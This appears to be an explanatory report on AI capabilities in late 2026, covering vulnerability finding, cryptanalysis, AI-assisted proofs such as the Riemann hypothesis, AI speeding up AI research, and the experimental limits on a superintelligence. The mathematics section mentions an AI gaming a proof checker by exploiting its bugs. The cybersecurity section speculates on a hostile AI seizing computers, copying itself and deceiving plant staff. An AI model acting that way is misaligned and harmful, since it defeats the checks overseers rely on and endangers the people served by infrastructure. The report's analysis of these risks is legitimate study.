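Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to more capable models and better ways of filtering out their false alarms. Other software developers seem to have benefited too. Lbath and colleagues counted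 89,749 published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, against 39,638 a year earlier. Reports by companies and projects about their own software rose 2.8-fold, while reports by outsiders rose only 1.6-fold.

How far scanning protects a program depends on how many flaws it has. Suppose the owner fixes 99% of them, and an attacker with equally good AI can also find 99%, independently of the owner. For a program that began with n usable flaws, the attacker's chance of knowing at least one that the owner missed is

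1 − (1 − 0.99 × 0.01)ⁿ

This is about 9% for 10 flaws, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. In reality the two searches would not be independent, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. This helps an owner who searches first. An older estimate from Lbath and colleagues is that other people rediscover only 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year, but that rate may now be much higher. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and people were publicly discussing a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI had found, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

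Most of the delay in defending software now comes after a flaw is found. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had fixed the flaws described in only 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly, and in 25% of the 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first. Google's Big Sleep project sends far fewer reports, and 82 of its 87 led to fixes. The projects differ in other ways too, so the number of reports may not fully explain the gap in fix rates.

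In a sample of 1,417 vulnerabilities from one disclosure programme, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Large organisations can then take more than six months to install a fix on 90% of their machines. Together these delays can exceed nine months, which is longer than an open-weight model would take to catch up with today's best closed model if Epoch AI's estimate holds.

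Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks, and 8 of 21 Windows patches into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could do something similar for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per release, before users had received the updates.

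Patching in a hurry is risky. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. Patches can also break working systems. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Operators therefore have good reason to test a patch before they install it, but testing leaves the flaw open for longer.

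Attackers do not yet seem to have made much use of these delays. The US government keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that criminals or spies have exploited. For flaws added within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Lbath and colleagues cannot tell whether defenders have kept up with the large number of new flaws, or whether attackers are not yet using AI on a large scale or in ways the catalogue captures.

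### When both sides have AI

Some researchers expect AI to help attackers more than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheap agents make it worthwhile to attack small and unusual systems that attackers used to ignore, and that these agents can do harm without being expert hackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that an AI can write a plausible but false vulnerability report in seconds, while a human may need days to check it. Defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, although attackers can try to trick it.

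The complaint about false reports was justified in 2025, when only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid. By 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a large volume of high-quality reports, and much of the work had shifted from dismissing false reports to fixing real flaws.

Few people have directly tested whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes hacking contests in which every team ran identical systems, and AI agents attacked rivals' copies while protecting their own. Neither role had a significant advantage when the defenders had to fix flaws without interrupting the service. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI must favour attackers, because a small set of contests could miss a real difference. The contests also leave out the old machines that many hospitals and factories cannot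 easily update. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found no study that had tried any of them against an AI attacker.

Genewein and colleagues expect falling prices to lead attackers and defenders to use far more AI, and they suggest that cyber-defence may need the strongest models available. They do not say which side would have the advantage. Defenders who also had a superintelligence could use it to fix flaws in their software before an attack. If only the attacker had one, the flaws that weaker scanners cannot find would remain, and defenders would need protection that works without finding each flaw first.

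### Protection that does not depend on outthinking the attacker

Some programming languages automatically prevent a common class of memory-handling mistakes, which leaves no such flaws for any attacker to find. After Google began writing new Android code in these languages, such mistakes fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues consider this the best-supported of the 15 defences.

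Formal verification goes further. Engineers state exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. Even a superintelligent AI could not find a counterexample to a correct proof. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that Australian researchers verified in 2009. In a later US defence project, professional hackers got access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system, which ran on seL4, but failed to break into the flight controls from there.

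A proof covers only the properties stated in it, and it holds only if the hardware behaves as described. Lbath and colleagues note that when verified systems have failed, it has mostly been at their unverified interfaces with ordinary software. Verification is also laborious, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. AI could make it much less laborious. One company has used language models to prove that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries never crash, for inputs of limited size. This is a much weaker guarantee than seL4's, because a program that never crashes can still send a secret to the wrong person. In one test, AI models were also weak at writing code together with its specification and proof, but their recent record in mathematics suggests that this may soon change.

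A superintelligence could not use the internet to reach a physically separated computer, meaning one kept off every network. It would need some other route, usually a person carrying data. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant, probably on USB sticks, and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Its makers had to plan almost everything in advance because they could not count on sending it new instructions.

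Backups limit how long an attack can disrupt an organization. In 2017 malicious software wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The recovery depended partly on luck, because the only surviving copy of a crucial directory was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. A more patient attacker could corrupt the backups first, so the safest copies are ones that no networked computer can alter. Backups also can't undo the theft of secrets.

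### What happened to encryption in 2026

Sound encryption is impractical to break by guessing the key. AES-128, a standard method for encrypting stored and transmitted data, has 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An attacker therefore has to find a mathematical shortcut or steal the key from a computer that holds it.

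Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use have no shortcut for breaking them. Cryptographers trust them because experts have looked for one for decades without success, but that is weaker evidence that a more skilled attacker would also fail. The one-time pad is provably unbreakable, but it requires a random key as long as the message, which the users must share secretly and never reuse.

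In 2026 AI began to find shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method of signing messages designed to resist future quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The AI model Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that they had missed, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US government's selection process. The model also improved an attack on a shortened form of AES, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

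Other results left the hard mathematical problems behind encryption intact. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used agents to attack published research designs and found that eight failed. The flaws were in how the designs used hard mathematical problems, which themselves stayed hard. At the end of November, Anthropic released four papers on the lattice problems behind the new encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the standards, and the other three support their security. Rumours that AI had broken RSA, an older and very widely used method, were false.

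The most serious finding is still largely secret. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that the companies did not reveal which methods are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Two days later the *New York Times* reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and cryptocurrency wallets (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*).

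| Method | What AI found in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Key recovery for the smallest version in under four hours on one server | Withdrawn |
| AES-128 | An attack on 7 of its 10 rounds became 200 to 800 times faster, but still needs an impractical amount of data | Stands |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | New quantum attacks that would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe | Stand |
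| Elliptic curves | A major weakness, by the *New York Times* account | In doubt, with replacement under way |
| Eight research designs | Failures at the settings or for the claims their designers published | Broken as published, though the underlying problems stand |

A broken cryptographic method can be replaced with one based on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. This works only if someone who will report the weakness finds it before an attacker does. New encryption also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. A superintelligence that secretly broke a common signature method could do even more damage, because computers use signatures to check that software updates are genuine.

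### From computers to the physical world

An intruder can make a machine do only what the machine is able to do. Someone who takes over a power company's computers can cut off the electricity, but cannot use them to build a new power station. People on site may also be able to undo the damage. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand.

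Causing damage is therefore much easier than taking control. In spring 2026, a model was already able to disrupt a simulated plant on AISI's industrial range, and a well-planned, simultaneous attack on hospitals, water supplies and payment systems might kill many people. Running a plant for months is harder because it requires deliveries, repairs and staff, who will notice strange instructions. An intruder would have to deceive or pay the people involved, or hide its presence from them.

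Computers are the most useful thing a hostile AI could take over, because it could run more copies of itself on them. It could also steal money, designs and private messages without touching anything physical. Automation would let it control some physical work too, such as in a warehouse where robots do all the lifting and it would not need the workers' cooperation except for repairs.

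## In which fields of research has AI already overtaken people?

AI has gone furthest in research that requires little more than thought and calculation, such as mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. They also did much of the programming in AI research, although people still did a large share of the work in that field.

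### Famous problems that fell in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that in June the best model still scored only 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a test of problems the models had not seen, and fell short of top mathematicians. Five months later, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

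That mathematician was Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had earlier used the company's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to turn each point of a space into another point. It held that if such a rule is reversible close to every point, then polynomials can reverse it everywhere. A computer can easily check a counterexample by confirming that the rule meets the condition and that two different points end up in the same place, but finding one is much harder. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought this one "highly unlikely to be located by brute force", according to the essay *Brute intelligence*.

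In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, as Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics. At a singularity, the fluid's speed grows without limit. The result settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The official statement of that problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid. The agents worked autonomously, but they built on a long research programme by human mathematicians. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result.

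The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a simple estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million.

In August Anthropic described a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which Claude had found while trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where they might lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts were able to understand that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

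| Problem | Who found the answer | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Alpöge, using Claude Fable | Direct calculation |
| Forced Navier–Stokes equations | 10,000 OpenAI agents | Lean |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | An OpenAI model | Experts worked through the argument |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude, over months | Lean, with several independent checkers |

### Checking 17 million lines

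Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of code for Lean, which checks proofs step by step. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. No person could read it all, so confidence in the proof depends on Lean's checking.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did this in a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem matched the vetted statement, which ruled out the possibility that the code proved something else. Several checkers written in different programming languages then checked the raw proof. Two of them have been formally proven never to accept a false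 proof.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why such checkers had become necessary. AI models were good at finding bugs, including in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI with a difficult theorem to prove might look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless asked to.

### What mathematicians still did

The results differ in how much human help they needed. According to Torres's (2026) summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but according to a November dispatch in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its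 human guide's expertise.

Much of the remaining work is explanation. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and experts could not understand Alpöge's short outline. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Until then, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but cannot easily apply the proof's methods to other problems. People also still take responsibility for papers and answer questions about them, although about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI.

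AI also helped to check a rival proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford professor released a 940-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and Masullo considers the draft far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The speed of this progress surprised people who follow the subject closely. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

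A list of famous successes can mislead because companies seldom publish the problems their models failed to solve. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that AI might earlier have been solving problems that happened to suit it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign in advance, so nobody chose this example after seeing the result. Mathematicians had also worked on it for 167 years, so an AI and an expert together succeeded where the whole profession had not. Several other Millennium problems remain open.

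### The search for elliptic curves

AI made less difference to the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Mathematicians look for points on the curve whose coordinates are both whole numbers or fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few points can generate infinitely many. The rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the others.

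Raising the record rank from 28 to 29 took more than 18 years. In August 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days, as Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Both know the field well, but their prompt was relatively simple. By mid-October, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li held the record again, with a curve of rank at least 32.

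This is much faster than before. However, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a Quanta Magazine article from November 2026, reports that these AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) describes how Elkies and Klagsbrun used it to reach rank 29. They started from a surface that contains a family of curves, each with at least 17 independent points. They searched the most promising curves for extra points and found one with 12 more.

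Epoch AI had listed finding an elliptic curve of rank 30 as an open problem in the hope that an AI could do it only through a useful new idea, according to its *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*. Claude found one by improving an old search. Answers are easy to check because *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points, and a computer can quickly confirm that they lie on the curve and are independent. But a failed attempt reveals little about where to look next, and there is only one known curve of rank 32 to learn from. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, but if they do, no intelligence will find a curve that exceeds it.

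### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research combines programming, which a computer can test in minutes, with training runs that may last for months. The evaluator METR mostly studies the programming. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that its expanded set contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher writes that her forecasts for the end of 2026 seemed much too conservative about a month after she made them.

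METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually matched or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

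The companies' own reports are less dramatic. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

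All of these findings can be true together. METR reports how long a task the best models can manage half the time, on tasks with a clear test of success. A research project contains many tasks, including some that models do badly, and the slow ones hold back the rest:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time AI cannot save + remaining share ÷ AI's speed advantage)

If AI could do 46% of the work in a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish 1.85 times as fast. If researchers also spent half of the original calendar time waiting for training runs, the speedup would fall to 1.3 times. Real gains would be smaller, because people have to describe the tasks, check the results and redo the failures. At DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

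DeepMind also based its conclusion on a different measure, an index of its models' capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. If improvements get harder to find each year, AI may have helped just enough to keep progress steady. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed quickly or the same help carries different weight in the managers' judgement and in the index.

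So AI has overtaken skilled people at many individual parts of AI research, but it has not yet replaced the laboratory as a whole.

### Would computing power limit recursive improvement?

Recursive improvement is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. A company with an AI that is good at AI research could run thousands of copies of it, but the copies would have to share the chips needed to test their ideas. Progress could accelerate without more chips if clever thinking can replace experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, most of the copies would spend their time waiting for chips.

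Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies will raise their ratio of computing power to researchers by about σ%. When σ is above 1, either input can largely stand in for the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. A standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is

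research output = (½C^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here C is computing power and L is research labour, human or AI, and both start at 1. In the table, C stays fixed and only L increases.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | about 330 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6. At that value, adding many more AI researchers could speed up progress enormously with the chips companies already have. Their second model assumed that useful experiments must be close to the size of the leading AI systems. Because those systems grew so quickly, each experiment became far more expensive.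 This model gave a σ of about zero, which means extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in 2025 that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has been falling for years, yet algorithms have kept improving. If large experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. However, some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers can find out which only by training large ones.

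Neither estimate is strong evidence about a world full of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu used about ten years of data from four companies, during which human staff grew gradually, and σ might be quite different if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold. A company could learn more by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Even a high σ would not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

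The mathematical results of 2026 give some support to people who expect thinking to replace experiments. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the construction of better AI. But volunteers could check even this enormous proof in a day on ordinary computers. Testing a new training method may occupy a data centre for weeks, so the same skill would bring slower progress in AI research.

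### Why some fields yielded early

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, programming and the search for software flaws. In all three fields, a computer can check the answers, often within minutes. AI has plenty of earlier work to learn from, and the research needs little equipment apart from computers. Drug research also has plenty of data, but its tests are slow and need a laboratory.

Checkable answers probably matter most. They let a company train a model by trial and error without paying someone to grade every attempt. They also make unreliable models useful. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker can pick out a correct answer from the hundreds of wrong ones.

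These features make early success more likely but don't guarantee it. Research on elliptic curves has most of them, yet AI has found only a few new records there, using a known technique. It is also uncertain how well AI's skill in such fields carries over to fields that lack these features. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

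History fits the pattern badly, although historians need hardly any equipment. No computer can check an explanation of why the Roman Republic fell. New evidence may never turn up, and many documents are in archives that nobody has scanned. We should therefore expect AI to do best on the few parts of the work that have a definite answer, such as filling gaps in damaged inscriptions. Researchers can test a program on this by hiding letters that they already know. In such a test in 2022, Google DeepMind's program Ithaca restored ancient Greek texts with 62% accuracy. Historians managed 25% working alone and 72% with Ithaca.

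It is hard to tell whether AI is behind people on the larger questions of history. A model that had read every surviving source might explain the fall of the Roman Republic better than any historian, but historians have no agreed test for which explanation is better. The list of fields where AI has clearly overtaken people therefore partly reflects where we can compare their performance. The lack of a test also makes such a model harder to build, because a company cannot reward better explanations in training if its graders do not recognise them.

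## Must new physical technology wait for experiments?

Engineers can usually test their ideas, for example by building a new battery and seeing how long it lasts, but every test takes materials, equipment and time. If a superintelligence could predict how a battery, drug or weapon would behave, it could skip most of the tests and quickly overtake human engineers. But thinking a thousand times faster might not help it much if it had to experiment as they do.

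### Physics from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a great mind could learn from a few observations. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit a second. After a month and a half, about four million bits have arrived and form a picture, and another picture follows every ten years. Scientists work out that the pictures show objects in a universe with five dimensions of space. By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

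Yudkowsky then claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would consider the theory as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

Yudkowsky accepts one strict limit on such feats. On average, a bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Picking one theory out of a million equally probable ones therefore takes at least 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A webcam frame can contain millions of bits, far more than this minimum, but only bits that have some connection with the question are useful.

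titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that hardly any of those bits reveal what gravity is. The first few frames show that the apple accelerates steadily, and later frames mostly repeat this. They don't show why it accelerates. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything near it. To arrive at Newton's theory that all masses attract each other, the machine would have to assume that there was something out of view about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

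A film of two apples would not show the gravity between them. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, gravity moves each one about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. Choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's required even finer measurements. For example, Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

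titotal's essay includes pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both came from computer graphics software that simulated neither theory of gravity. A machine that confidently deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

One reader replied that Einstein's equations are short, and that a superintelligence might find them as natural as Newton's. Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider Einstein's theory, and this reply may be enough to defend that claim. But an engineer needs to know which theory is true, and the frames are consistent with both, much as the hospital records in the earlier example were consistent with either drug being better.

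AI could be dangerous even if Yudkowsky was wrong that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity as a hypothesis from a few video frames of a falling apple. Designing a biological weapon doesn't require rediscovering relativity. A real superintelligence would also start with every physics textbook, and titotal agrees that it would have far more to work with than a few frames. How fast it could invent things depends more on how much it could learn from the data people have already collected than on what it could infer from so little.

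### What Archimedes could not have known

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that the limits of existing knowledge would hold back even the greatest mind. His example is Archimedes, who may have been as intelligent as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity in the third century BC. Nobody had yet invented algebraic notation or calculus, recorded the planets' movements precisely enough, or done the experiments on light that led to Einstein's theory.

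Thinking alone could overcome some of these obstacles but not others. Archimedes could in principle have invented algebra by thinking, but he could not have measured the speed of light that way. He had only one lifetime, while many fast copies of an AI could do thousands of years of thinking in a month. They could invent whatever mathematics they needed, but would still lack any measurement that nobody had made.

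A superintelligence would also have far more scientific literature to draw on than Archimedes had, and that literature probably contains discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One described how fish oil affects the blood, and the other described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial later supported the idea. A superintelligence could make such connections across all of science, though someone would still have to test them.

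A superintelligence might also calculate the result of an experiment instead of doing it. Physicists already know the laws that govern the atoms in a drug or a battery. But the computation needed for an exact answer on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. At room temperature, an error in the approximated energy of less than 2% of the strength of a typical carbon-carbon bond can change the predicted speed of a reaction tenfold. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, but it would still need facts that don't follow from the laws of physics alone, such as which proteins a diseased liver cell contains.

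### A model of research

Luuk also built a mathematical model of how intelligence speeds up research. An agent has a list of ideas, of which a share r are useful. With probability b, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best idea on the list. Otherwise it picks one at random. The chance that its next test is useful is therefore

b + (1 − b)r

Suppose b is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for a person. If half the ideas are useful, the superintelligence picks a useful one 95% of the time and the person 55%, so the superintelligence is about 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in ten is useful, the figures are 91% and 19%, and the superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, the speed ratio approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

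Luuk then simulated research projects with 100 possible discoveries, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. Most projects also included useless ideas, up to nine for every possible discovery. The agent tested one idea at a time until there was nothing left to gain. Some projects had ten key ideas that needed slow official approval. The table gives the average time each agent took over 100 runs.

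| Project | Time per test | Person (b = 0.1) | Superintelligence (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Speed-up over the person (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no useless ideas added | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three useless ideas per possible discovery | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine useless ideas per possible discovery | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
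| Digital, with approvals | 1, or 20 with approval | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine useless ideas per possible discovery | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 100, or 500 with approval | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Intelligence helped most when there were many bad ideas to avoid. Approvals reduced the superintelligence's lead because it wasted little time, so waiting made up most of its remaining time. Luuk concludes that a superintelligence could do physical research much faster than people and still take months or years.

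The most striking figures come largely from the model's assumptions. The perfect chooser needed only about nine tests in each project, but it took 902 units of time in the physical one and 9.4 in the digital one because Luuk made each physical test 100 times as long. The ceiling of 9 follows from setting the person's b at 0.1 and the superintelligence's at 0.9, but nobody has measured b for a real scientist. If the person's b were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100, and when Luuk used that value, the simulated speed-up in the physical project rose to 55.

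The model also keeps the length of each test fixed, however clever the agent is. Luuk replies that a faster method is itself an idea that needs testing, but accepts that better instruments could speed up all later tests, an effect the simulation leaves out. Suppose each test takes 100 units of time, and an agent spends 500 units developing a method that makes tests ten times as fast. A project of nine tests then takes 590 units instead of 900. A project of 100 tests takes 1,500 instead of 10,000, so a clever agent would gain far more on a long project.

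A well-designed experiment can reveal much more than the tests in the model, which give only a yes or a no about one idea. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. If the chemicals do not interfere with one another, a researcher can find the right one in ten tests by mixing half of them together, checking whether the mixture kills the bacterium, and repeatedly halving the group that contains the right one. A robot with 1,000 small dishes could test all the chemicals at once.

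As Luuk points out, intelligence matters less when tests are cheap and easy to run in parallel, because anyone can try everything. Running tests in parallel cannot remove the wait when each test depends on the result of the one before. If every test takes equally long,

shortest possible time = number of tests in the longest chain × time per test

The model also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence could shorten the chain by guessing several steps ahead and preparing for each possible result. But it overstates what intelligence can do by assuming that a perfect chooser knows which idea is best before testing any of them. Luuk regards this as unrealistic for an agent that still has something to learn.

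### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that experiments take time but expects AI to speed up biology enormously. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more people achieve when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. More intelligence may achieve little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that could keep the returns low, and suggests that intelligence could eventually find ways round some of them.

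| Limiting factor | Example | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learn from cells in a dish what used to take live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have too few results to choose between theories of particles | Build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are unpredictable far ahead | Little, in general |
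| Constraints from humans | Laws require clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

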